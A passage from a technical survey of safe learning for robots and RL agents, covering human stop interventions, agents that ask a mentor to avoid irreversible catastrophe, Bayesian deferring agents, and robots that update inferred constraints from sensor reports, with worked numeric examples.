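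Poletti and colleagues cover large environments by writing the cost as a weighted sum of features and estimating the weights by sampling from the posterior. The features come from a network trained only to reach the goal, so they could miss a hazard that has no effect on the reward. The learner also uses the estimated cost as a penalty on the reward, which may not carry over to a new task.

The test used a simulated robot with one goal and five hazards. After 100 rounds with ten pieces of feedback each, the robot collected about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without feedback, and violated fewer constraints. Reaching a hazard sends the robot back to the start, which makes the gain in reward less surprising. The simulated teacher also followed exactly the formula the learner assumed.

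### Do people stop agents this way?

To check the formula against people, Poletti and colleagues showed nine videos of a simulated robot to 100 volunteers, who said whether they would stop it and at which time step. The researchers compared the answers for four videos with the model's stop times at four values of $\gamma$. For three of those four videos, the volunteers' median stop time was close to at least one of the model's times. This test is lenient because the best value of $\gamma$ could differ from video to video. The volunteers judged a fixed agent, and no robot learned from their answers.

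More recent evidence challenges the assumption that the current state and policy explain a person's decision to intervene. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 200,000 steps of eight people supervising a simulated robot arm. The quality of the robot's current action, relative to the best available one, was nearly the same whether or not people intervened. The interventions differed in that the robot had stopped making progress over the preceding steps.

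If people supervising a constraint learner behaved this way, the learner would infer hazards where the robot had only got stuck. The result may not carry over completely, because the eight participants took control to help the robot finish a task, whereas someone guarding an emergency stop is watching for danger.

Whether a person stops the robot also depends on what they expect it to do. *MILE* (2025) models the decision to intervene using the person's prediction of the robot's behaviour and the effort of intervening. A supervisor who expects a robot to turn away from a hazard won't stop it, and one who finds pressing the button a nuisance will let small risks pass. In both cases, a learner that uses the stop formula with the robot's true policy would treat the absence of a stop as evidence of safety.

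### What a stop leaves open

A learner that is stopped finds out that it should not continue, but not what it should do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a lunar lander whose supervisor stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. The paper's method keeps the agent close to an earlier policy that has already learned something about landing. A constraint learner instead has a known reward that gives it a reason to land.

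The reward doesn't help with hazards the agent never approaches. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) explains that, in reward learning, an emergency stop only compares a trajectory with its own shortened version, whereas a person comparing two separate trajectories can reveal differences that no stop would. The paper proves that a full set of such comparisons leaves less ambiguity than stops do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) recommends stops only as a supplement to other feedback, because they are infrequent and carry little information.

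Still, a stop usually shows when the danger occurred more precisely than a label on a 500-step trajectory does. But someone has to watch live, even while nothing is going wrong. An evaluator for RLSF can work between rounds and skip familiar trajectories. On the benchmarks where each trajectory needs one label, labels therefore take less human effort than stops over long training runs.

Stops are better than trajectory labels at preventing harm. An RLSF label arrives after the trajectory ends, when any violations have already happened. Low and colleagues warn that TraCeS also produces unsafe runs early in training. With $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the simulated supervisor would let the agent reach the hazard less than 2 per cent of the time. A real person needs time to react, however. When Pronovost and colleagues delayed the stops in simulation, the method that learned only to avoid stops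 got worse, because the stops no longer coincided with the actions that caused them.

Learning from old recordings avoids new violations. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of runs, each cut off at its first unsafe step. After every step, a network uses the run so far to predict whether it will end in a violation. The rise in the prediction becomes the cost of that step. If the predictions for a four-step unsafe run are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, the rises are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. These add up to 0.9, so the last step's cost is increased to 0.3 to bring the total to 1.

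In simulated driving and a robot-arm task, the method cut violation rates about fivefold. It was also more robust than two simpler methods when Gelo and colleagues moved the stops by up to 15 steps or reversed the labels of a fifth of the runs. But it needs existing recordings of unsafe behaviour, and the learner can't query anything they leave out. The learned costs also reflect association rather than cause. If the recorded drivers often changed lanes shortly before a collision, the learner may penalise lane changes even where they are safe.

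## Asking a mentor when mistakes are irreversible

Labels and stops teach a learner about violations that have happened or nearly happened. A surgical robot can't safely learn that way, and it can't ask for every permission in advance because it never meets exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent in this position. At each step, the agent sees its situation and either acts by itself or asks a mentor to show what they would do, then does the same. The agent can therefore make a mistake of its own only when it decides not to ask.

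### The chance of getting through every step

Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" to mean any harm that nobody can repair, such as a car crash or a serious medical error. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability that action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe through all $T$ steps.

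Small risks compound quickly over many steps. If each step is 99.9 per cent safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent requires cutting the risk per step to about one in 100,000.

Standard online learning uses the sum of the payoffs instead, and counts an agent as successful if its average loss per step shrinks to zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does well by that measure. But if each mistake has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

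The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions. Plaut and colleagues therefore measure its regret against the mentor's policy $\pi^m$:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

If the mentor would get through 1,000 steps with probability 0.999 and the agent with probability 0.368, the regret is 0.631. The goal is for the regret to approach zero as the number of steps $T$ grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor also approaches zero.

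### When an earlier answer still applies

To ask less often, the agent has to reuse old answers in new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. For some number $L$ and any two situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do in $x$ and copying what the mentor did in $x'$. This difference is assumed to grow no faster than the distance between $x$ and $x'$. Methods that certify new states from measured safety values use a similar smoothness assumption, but this agent has no such measurements.

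Suppose a robot comes to streams of different depths and must cross or turn back. Turning back is always safe. Crossing is safe in water less than 40 cm deep, but in deeper water the current sweeps the robot away. The mentor is careful and crosses only up to 30 cm. If the mentor answers "cross" at 28 cm and the robot copies that answer at 33 cm, the robot departs from the mentor's policy but comes to no harm. It would be swept away only if it copied a "cross" answer to a stream at least 10 cm deeper than the one the mentor answered for. Local generalisation therefore holds with $L=10$ per metre, which allows the payoff to fall from 1 to 0 over 10 cm.

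If the mentor crossed right up to 40 cm, no value of $L$ would work, because an answer from just below the limit would be fatal just above it. Local generalisation can therefore work with a hard constraint as long as the mentor keeps a margin. A wider margin allows a smaller $L$, and the agent doesn't need to know $L$.

### Why asking rarely fails in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that local generalisation alone isn't enough to avoid catastrophe if the agent asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps. The agent's worst-case regret then approaches 1, meaning the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is nearly certain to cause one. The result holds even if situations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and even if the agent knows $L$ and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

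The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is perfectly safe there. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and dips to $1-L/(2f)$ in the middle. Both actions are safe at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives no information about which action is safe in any other.

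With a million steps, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, an agent that can ask 100 times leaves at least 99 per cent of the sections without a question, and in those it can only guess. Each wrong action adds at most 0.005 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, but the agent chooses wrongly about half the time, so its chance of getting through all million steps is only about four in a million.

The number of sections must exceed the number of questions, so that most sections stay unexplored, but it must be smaller than the number of steps. If there were as many sections as steps, the wrong actions would be too mild, and an agent that always chose wrongly would still have at least a 61 per cent chance of surviving when $L=1$.

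This describes the worst case, which becomes more complicated as $T$ grows. An agent could still do well in a fixed environment where the mentor's behaviour follows a simple pattern.

### Mentors simple enough to learn

The positive theorem requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. A class can meet this condition in two ways, depending on how situations arise.

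The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of situations for which it contains a policy for every possible combination of answers. In the stream example, the class might consist of all policies that cross up to some depth and turn back beyond it. Its VC dimension is 1, because no policy in it turns back at 20 cm and crosses at 50 cm. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are smoothed, meaning each is drawn from a distribution at most $1/\sigma$ times as concentrated as the uniform one. With depths of up to a metre and $\sigma=0.1$, the streams' depths could all fall within one 10 cm band, but they couldn't all be exactly the same.

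Without smoothing, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner by choosing each situation in response to what the learner has done so far, even though some policy in the class is always right. The dimension is infinite for the stream policies because the adversary can keep presenting the midpoint of the depths still in doubt without end.

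### The algorithm

The algorithm combines a standard learning method, Hedge, with a rule for unfamiliar situations. Hedge keeps a weight for each policy and chooses policies at random in proportion to their weights. Since the class may be infinite, the agent first replaces it with a finite list of policies that approximates it closely, and gives them all equal weight. It also sets a small number $\varepsilon$ according to $T$. At each step it then does the following:

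1. With probability $p=1/\sqrt{\varepsilon T}$, it asks the mentor as a routine check and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy, which proposes an action.
3. It searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor took the proposed action.
4. If that situation is more than $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ away, where $n$ is the number of features, or if there is none, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
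5. If the situation is close enough, it takes the proposed action without asking.

When the agent considers crossing the stream, it therefore compares the current depth only with depths at which the mentor has crossed. A record of the mentor turning back at a nearby depth doesn't make crossing familiar.

Hedge limits how often the agent would depart from the mentor, and the distance rule limits the extra risk each time to $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$. Plaut and colleagues set $\varepsilon=T^{-2n/(2n+1)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of mistakes then grows as $T^{1/(2n+1)}$, while the extra risk from each shrinks faster, as $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$. Multiplying the two gives the regret bound, which stands here beside the bound on the number of questions $|Q_T|$:

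$$\mathbb{E}[R_T]\le\tilde O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\right),\qquad \mathbb{E}\,|Q_T|\le\tilde O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\Big(\frac d\sigma+D^n\Big)\right).$$

Here $d$ is the VC or Littlestone dimension, and $D$ is the largest distance between two situations. The Littlestone case does not involve $\sigma$. Most of the questions are routine checks. The distance rule needs fewer, because each stored answer makes nearby situations familiar for that action, and the stored answers soon cover a bounded space.

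The same method works with more than two actions. The agent runs one copy of the algorithm for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it. It queries the mentor when any copy calls for a query or when no copy predicts "yes". Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions.

### How long self-sufficiency takes

Leaving out constants and logarithms and setting $L=1$, the bounds work out as follows:

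| Steps | Features | Mistakes | Extra risk per mistake | Regret | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 10,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 2 | 251 | 0.000016 | 0.004 | 6% |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 52% |

With one feature, the agent becomes fairly independent of the mentor, but with ten, it still asks for help on half its steps after a trillion steps. It would need $10^{42}$ steps to reduce that to a tenth of its steps, and a camera image has thousands of features.

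The constants make this worse. For a million steps, one feature and a VC dimension of 1, the part of the mistake bound that comes from Hedge is about 2,600 rather than 100. That alone raises the regret bound from 0.01 to 0.26. The agent also has to update its list of policies, which could contain $10^{56}$ policies for a VC dimension of 10. The theorem shows that safe learning of this kind is possible in principle, but nobody could run this algorithm on a realistic problem.

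For a single feature, Plaut and colleagues give a simpler algorithm with explicit constants, which works even if an adversary chooses every situation. The agent divides the line into buckets of length $1/g$, asks the mentor once in each bucket it visits, and reuses the answer throughout that bucket. After $T/g$ steps in a bucket, it splits the bucket in two and asks again in any half that has no answer yet. If the mentor's policy consists of at most $K$ intervals with one action each, the agent asks at most $(D+4)g$ questions, and its regret is at most $2LKT/g^2$.

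In the stream example, $K=2$, $L=10$ and depths range from zero to a metre. With a million steps and $g=T^{3/4}$, the robot asks at most about 158,000 questions, and its chance of being swept away is at most 4 percentage points higher than the mentor's. A robot that knew about the mentor's 10 cm margin could use fixed buckets of 5 cm. It would never copy a "cross" answer deeper than 35 cm, so it could stay safe permanently with 20 questions. The robot in the example asks more questions because it doesn't know the margin.

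### Mentors who are late, wrong or outside the class

The agent must be able to ask at any step and get an answer before it acts. This is plausible when a surgeon is standing beside a robot, but less so when a car encounters something unfamiliar at high speed and the mentor is a backup driver.

The mentor also has to be safe, since the agent only learns to be about as safe as the mentor. An agent that matches a mentor whose steps are each 99.9 per cent safe still has a 63 per cent risk of catastrophe over 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no nearly safe mentor, it may be better not to build it.

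The theorem also assumes that the mentor follows one fixed policy and never makes mistakes. Suppose a tired mentor wrongly says "cross" at 50 cm. The robot now counts crossing at around that depth as familiar, and only the policy weights can still keep it out of the water. People have to answer so many questions in this scheme that such mistakes are likely.

If the mentor's policy lies outside the known class, the distance rule still limits the extra risk from each mistake, but nothing limits the number of mistakes. In the million-step example, an extra risk of 0.0001 on every step would make catastrophe almost certain.

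The measure of similarity also has to reflect differences in danger. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray. These probably carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place the two far apart. The agent needs only the distance from its current situation to the nearest stored one, not the whole measure. In practice, a detector of unfamiliar inputs would provide this distance, but building a reliable one remains an open problem.

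Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because if every departure from the mentor's policy were fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible with a vanishing query rate, even for smoothed situations and a finite VC dimension.

### An action is not a constraint

When the mentor turns back at 33 cm, the robot learns that turning back is acceptable, but not that crossing is forbidden. In this example, crossing would be safe. The mentor might have turned back out of caution or because a bridge was nearby. The mentor's answer is therefore as ambiguous as a demonstration, and the algorithm has no step for resolving that ambiguity.

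When the task changes, a mentor's earlier answers about which action to take may mislead the agent unless the goal is one of its features. On the nine-cell grid, a mentor who moves right from (1,2) on the way to (3,1) hasn't shown that moving up to (1,3) is forbidden. If the goal becomes (1,3), the mentor's policy changes too. A direct answer about whether (1,3) is allowed would remain valid for every goal.

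A learner that knows the reward could use the mentor's answers as more demonstrations and infer constraints from the opportunities for reward that the mentor passed up. That would combine the two approaches, but the safety guarantee here covers only imitation of the mentor.

### Earning reward without resets

A robot that turns back at every stream is safe but delivers nothing. The 2024 paper leaves open whether an agent can both stay safe and earn a high reward while asking a vanishing number of questions in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. The 2025 follow-up proves that it can, under similar assumptions.

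The follow-up calls the difficulty the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help cannot tell them apart. Many theories avoid the problem by assuming resets or recoverable errors. Others judge the agent only by how well it acts from where it ends up, so an agent in Hell counts as optimal. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor separately from the same start and compare total rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of nearly $T$.

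The proof has three parts. The first shows that a learner designed to see the right answer at every time step still works when it sees answers at only a random sample of time steps, though it makes more mistakes. The second adds the distance rule, which makes the learner avoid catastrophe. The third bounds the regret in reward without changing the algorithm. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its guarantee covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including ones defined by where its actions lead. This keeps the states it visits close to those the mentor would visit, and the regret in reward is at most $T+1$ times the additive regret in avoiding catastrophe.

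Over $T$ steps with $n$ features, both the reward regret and the number of questions grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. At that rate, an agent with one feature and a million steps asks the mentor on about 3 per cent of steps and loses about 3 per cent of the maximum reward. With ten features, it takes $10^{22}$ steps to bring either figure down to 10 per cent.

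The theorem also requires that copying the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar next states. If the policy class has only a finite VC dimension, each next state must also be random enough to count as smoothed, which excludes a machine that moves with perfect precision. The follow-up describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use and suggests giving the agent initial data so that the agent doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. The demonstrations used for constraint inference could serve as this data.

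Practical work often deals with a milder kind of irreversibility. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train agents to recognise and avoid states they can't leave by themselves, such as one where a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, and to ask for help after entering one, which works only if someone can put the object back.

### Bayesian agents that defer

In earlier theories, the agent used probabilities instead of distances to decide when to ask. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how an advisor behaves. It picks one at random according to its probability and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. The agent takes an action itself only if every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. Otherwise, it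 lets the advisor act.

The agent asks its advisor whenever even one of its candidate hypotheses disagrees with the rest, unless that hypothesis is so improbable that the agent has discarded it. A learner that asks where its hypotheses disagree most would give little weight to a single improbable one. The method requires an advisor that never enters a trap and takes the best action with at least some small probability. Under those conditions, the agent's average reward approaches the optimum, even if the advisor's doesn't.

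For an effective horizon of $H$ steps, the number of delegations grows as $H^{1/4}$ and the regret as $H^{3/4}$. But the regret bound also grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, a factor of 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. In that case, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds roughly a trillion steps. Kosoy also assumes finitely many states, so the agent can eventually see the advisor act in each.

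*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers an infinite list of world-models, in environments that may depend on the whole history. The agent keeps just enough of the most probable models to cover a share $\beta$ of its posterior, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It defers to a mentor when, under a model drawn from the posterior, the mentor would do better by more than a random margin, or when the agent's own worst-case value is zero. In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor and almost stops deferring.

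The safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event $E$ that is simple enough for the models to describe, the agent is never the first to cause it, with probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} .$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model $\mu$, and $c_E$ is the relative prior weight of a model that matches $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before $E$ happens, observations can't distinguish the two models. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent therefore keeps the zero-reward model in its set, and the worst case for any plan that causes $E$ is zero reward from then on. With $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.1$, 99 per cent confidence requires $\beta=0.99999$.

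Nobody has to define the bad events in advance, which is an advantage over methods that need a list of features or candidate constraints. But the agent also avoids harmless novelties. It won't be the first to open a new door, even if the room behind it is safe. This resembles the conservative reading of demonstrations, with the mentor gradually adding to what is allowed. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that computing the agent's policy is intractable except for very simple classes of models.

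An agent can apply the same caution to imitation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), the imitator deliberately underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each action. It acts with those reduced probabilities and asks the demonstrator the rest of the time. If its estimates for the two available actions are 0.5 and 0.3, it asks with probability 0.2. If an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge is then bounded, again without resets.

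*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable environment will eventually destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, unless near-perfect reward is available forever. This is because such an agent has to keep trying everything. The paper's alternative, Mentee, avoids this problem by leaving exploration to a mentor, who acts whenever Mentee expects to learn enough from watching. In a small simulated environment with traps, Mentee outperformed both the agents that explored alone and its own weak mentor.

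Cohen and colleagues also explain when to prefer a mentor to a supervisor with a stop button. If people can recognise a dangerous action as it begins, a stop button is better because it interferes less with the agent. But some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated that a person would neither recognise them nor carry them out. A supervisor would let the agent continue with such a sequence, whereas a mentor choosing the actions would avoid it, even without knowing it was dangerous.

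## Updating inferred constraints while a robot acts

A robot without a mentor can still use its own sensors to rule out, as it works, some of the constraints that the demonstrations left possible. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) developed a method for this in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*. Their earlier planner allowed only paths that were safe under every remaining candidate constraint, but a cluttered room often has no such path. The newer planner allows some risk and replans when the sensors show that its path is unsafe or that a better one exists.

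### All the constraints that fit

The method assumes that the forbidden region is a union of boxes and that the demonstrated paths roughly satisfy the KKT conditions. On a floor plan, each box has four unknowns, the positions of its sides. A demonstration that touches three sides determines three of these positions and leaves the fourth unknown.

To find all the parameter values that fit the demonstrations, the algorithm first looks for the largest block of values that all fit. It can check a whole block at once, because a linear condition that holds at the worst value in a block holds throughout the block. The algorithm stores the block, excludes it from the search and looks for the next largest, until no such block is left. For unions of boxes, Chou and colleagues prove that the search ends and that the stored blocks cover all the values that fit.

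They then turn this set into a belief (a posterior over the parameters). Unlike Scobee and Sastry, they treat the demonstrations as equally likely under every constraint that fits them, so larger forbidden regions don't get a higher likelihood.

Suppose a forbidden zone blocks a corridor from an unknown position $\theta$ to the end wall at 12. The demonstrations show that 4 is safe and 10 is forbidden, and every $\theta$ in between is equally likely. Moving to 5 violates the constraint if $\theta$ is below 5, so the risk is $(5-4)/(10-4)=1/6$. The risk of moving to 8 is 2/3.

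These risks depend on the prior. The paper also tests a prior that weights boxes in proportion to their size. In the corridor, that prior would raise the risk of reaching 5 from 1/6 to 1/4.

### Planning with a limited risk

The probability that a path $\xi$ is safe is the total belief in the constraints it satisfies. The planner looks for the cheapest path with

$$\Pr(\xi\text{ safe})=\int_{\{\theta:\ \xi\text{ is safe under }\theta\}}b(\theta)\,d\theta\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon .$$

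This integral is hard to compute when the region has a complicated shape. The planner therefore chooses a few separate blocks of parameter values along with the path, requires the path to be safe for every value in them, and adds up their volumes. It may miss values for which the path is safe, but it never counts one for which the path is unsafe. If the belief is right, the risk is at most $\varepsilon$, though a better path may exist.

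When avoiding violations matters most, the planner minimises $\varepsilon$ while still allowing a path. When cost matters too, it minimises the cost divided by the probability of safety. If a route that reaches 5 in the corridor costs 10 and is safe with probability $5/6$, its score is $10/(5/6)=12$, so the robot prefers a certainly safe route only if that route costs less than 12.

With curved constraints or complicated robots, the planner uses a random sample of candidate constraints instead, and the guarantee no longer holds.

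### Deleting what an observation contradicts

Some sensor readings concern a single state. For example, a laser scan can show that a particular point is empty. Contact often gives less precise information. If a joint of a robot arm meets unexpected resistance, something has touched the arm beyond that joint, but the resistance doesn't show where. The robot can infer only that at least one point on that part of the arm is in a forbidden place.

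The method therefore stores reports as groups of states. Let $\mathfrak C_s$ be the groups that contain at least one safe state, and $\mathfrak C_{\neg s}$ the groups that contain at least one unsafe state. A report about a single state is a group of one. If $\mathcal F$ is the set of parameters that fit the demonstrations, those that also fit the reports are

$$\mathcal F'=\Big\{\theta\in\mathcal F:\ \text{each }G\in\mathfrak C_s\text{ has a state safe under }\theta,\ \text{each }G\in\mathfrak C_{\neg s}\text{ has a state unsafe under }\theta\Big\},$$

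and the new belief is

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p(\theta)}{\int_{\mathcal F'}p(\theta')\,d\theta'}&\text{if }\theta\in\mathcal F',\\[2ex]0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p$ is the prior. In words, the robot deletes every candidate that contradicts a report and scales up the others until their probabilities add up to one.

Here is what different reports would do in the corridor, each starting from the demonstrations alone:

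| Report | Possible values of $\theta$ | Risk of reaching 5 | Risk of reaching 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 10 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 7 is safe | 7 to 10 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 5 is unsafe | 4 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one of 5 and 9 is unsafe | 4 to 9 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| At least one of 5 and 9 is safe | 5 to 10 | 0 | 3/5 |

Once 7 is reported safe, the robot can be less conservative at the same risk tolerance. If it accepts a risk of 1/6, its limit moves from 5 to 7.5. A vague contact report rules out far fewer candidates than an exact one. Learning that 5 is unsafe removes five sixths of the candidates, while learning that 5 or 9 is unsafe removes only one sixth.

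### A loaded drone, an arm and a maze

Chou and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. They report violations or path costs, not the share of runs that succeeded.

| Robot | Unknown constraint | Sensors | Result with the belief | Other planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with a load | One obstacle and a limit on control effort | Bump and torque | 0.54 violations per run | 1.30 (sampled constraints), 9.10 (optimistic) |
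| Seven-joint arm | A shelf, and a box missing from the model | Joint torque | Path cost 8.19 | 18.24 (no demonstrations or box model), 143.31 (optimistic) |
| Drone in a maze | Five obstacles of uncertain size | Laser, two-metre range | Path cost 1.28 | 6.29 (certainly safe paths only), 5.51 (optimistic) |

The optimistic planners assume that uncertain space is free and replan when they are wrong. In the drone tasks, they make an exception for a small margin around known obstacles. The sampling planner draws possible constraints at random and obeys as many as it can without making the problem unsolvable.

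The loaded drone had one demonstration to learn from, and no path within its time limit was safe under every candidate constraint. It flew over all the possible obstacles, at the risk of overloading its motors, and would switch to a prepared backup path if the torque sensors detected an overload. In one run it overloaded the motors on the first step, then reached the goal without another violation. In the same setting, the sampling planner had six violations and the optimistic planner had 25.

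The method predicted that the first plan would satisfy the true constraint 69 per cent of the time. Combined with its predictions for the backup plans, this implies about 0.53 violations per run, close to the measured 0.54. But the researchers drew the true constraints from the same belief that the planner used, so the agreement supports the calculation but doesn't show whether the belief is realistic. Even under these favourable conditions, nearly a third of runs had at least one violation.

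The arm had two demonstrations, which showed part of the shelf. It swung wide of the uncertain area and hit a box that wasn't in its model. The robot recorded that at least one of 300 points on its hand was unsafe and that the space it had already crossed was safe. No single box was consistent with all of this data, so the method switched to two boxes, replanned and reached the goal. With imperfect demonstrations by a person in virtual reality, the arm hit the same box and finished with a cost of 7.78. The arm results are single figures without a spread.

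In the maze, the belief helped the drone avoid a gap that was probably a dead end, while the optimistic planner explored that gap. The planner that required certainty never had to update its plan, but it took a long route.

None of these comparisons tests the method with only the update removed. The evidence therefore supports planning with a belief and revising it, but doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the revision.

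Updating can also be slow. A laser scan of 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds to process, but processing the arm's single contact took 30 minutes because any combination of the 300 points could have been unsafe. The robot can compute its responses in advance if its model includes every obstacle, but the model in the arm test was missing one.

### Looking and bumping

A robot can get the same report by sensing harmlessly or by violating the constraint. In the corridor, a robot whose laser has a two-metre range can stand at 4, see as far as 6, and advance only through space it has already seen. A robot with only a bump sensor has to walk to 7 to find out whether 7 is safe, with an even chance of breaking the constraint on the way.

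In the maze, the planner required the drone to see every doubtful place while it could still brake. This prevented collisions by design, although the braking calculation used a simplified model of the drone's motion. For the loaded drone and the arm, by contrast, each report of an unsafe state meant that the robot had already violated a constraint.

*A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (2025) treats collisions with unknown obstacles as unavoidable for an arm that can't see. After each contact, the arm pulls back, updates a map of the probability that each small volume is occupied, and tries again. When it moves without contact, it marks the space it swept through as free. Colliding with obstacles to locate them may be acceptable for a slow arm among sturdy shelves, but not for one working next to a person.

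A robot could also make a detour just to look at something. The planner of Chou and colleagues doesn't reward such detours, since it scores a path by its cost and safety, not by what the robot might learn. Qiu and colleagues make a similar criticism of earlier constraint-learning methods, which could plan cautiously under uncertainty but didn't request demonstrations to reduce it.

### When a reading is wrong

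Suppose the forbidden zone in the corridor starts at 6, and a faulty sensor reports that 7 is safe. The update deletes every candidate value below 7, including the true one, and the robot treats 6.5 as certainly safe. If the robot then hits something at 6.5, no candidate is left. A method that responds by adding a box, as in the arm test, might infer a small separate obstacle at 6.5 and still treat 7 as free.

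Any wrong reading deletes the true constraint, because the two contradict each other, so even rare errors matter. If each of the 30,000 points in a laser scan had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong, about a quarter of scans would contain an error. Storing reports as groups doesn't solve this, because it allows for doubt about where a contact happened but not whether it happened.

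As with an expert's noisy answers, reweighting contradicted candidates is safer than deleting them. If the sensor is right 90 per cent of the time, the report that 7 is safe cuts the risk of reaching 5 from 17 to 3 per cent, whereas deletion would cut it to zero. The risk of reaching 8 falls from 67 to 40 per cent, compared with 33 per cent under deletion. An equally reliable report that 7 is unsafe would then restore the original belief. *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields* (2025) also plans with beliefs updated from noisy observations.

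### When the true constraint is not on the list

The arm recovered from a model with too few boxes because the data contradicted that model. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) analyses what a learner recovers when it assumes too few or too many simple shapes, and gives conditions under which every inferred shape overlaps the true forbidden region. Under those conditions, the learner infers no wholly imaginary obstacles, but it may still miss parts of the real region.

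A wrong model can also fit all the data, as the all-or-nothing rule could on the nine-cell grid. If the corridor had a second forbidden patch from 5 to 6, a correct report that 7 is safe would lead the robot to treat 5 as certainly safe. In an example from Chou and colleagues with a curved constraint, a contact on the right side of the map would remove the uncertainty about the left side. This saves a lot of exploration if the assumed formula is right, but if the formula is wrong, the robot stops being cautious about places it has never observed.

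*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) warns that a robot can mistake such errors for slight noise, especially if its model is flexible enough to explain almost anything. Detecting them takes a lot of varied data.

A learner can also misinterpret the constraint it has inferred. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that inverse constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failure states. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so a careful expert driving at that speed stays at least 40 metres from a wall. A laser scan may correctly show that the road 10 metres from the wall is empty, but a learner that relaxed its constraint because of that scan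 would allow the car into a state where it can't avoid a crash.

### Corrections from a supervisor

A person can supply evidence before a violation happens. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets a supervisor nudge the robot with commands such as "left" or "right" while it moves. The constraint is a weighted sum of features, and the robot learns the weights from only the direction of each nudge, since people are often unsure how hard to push.

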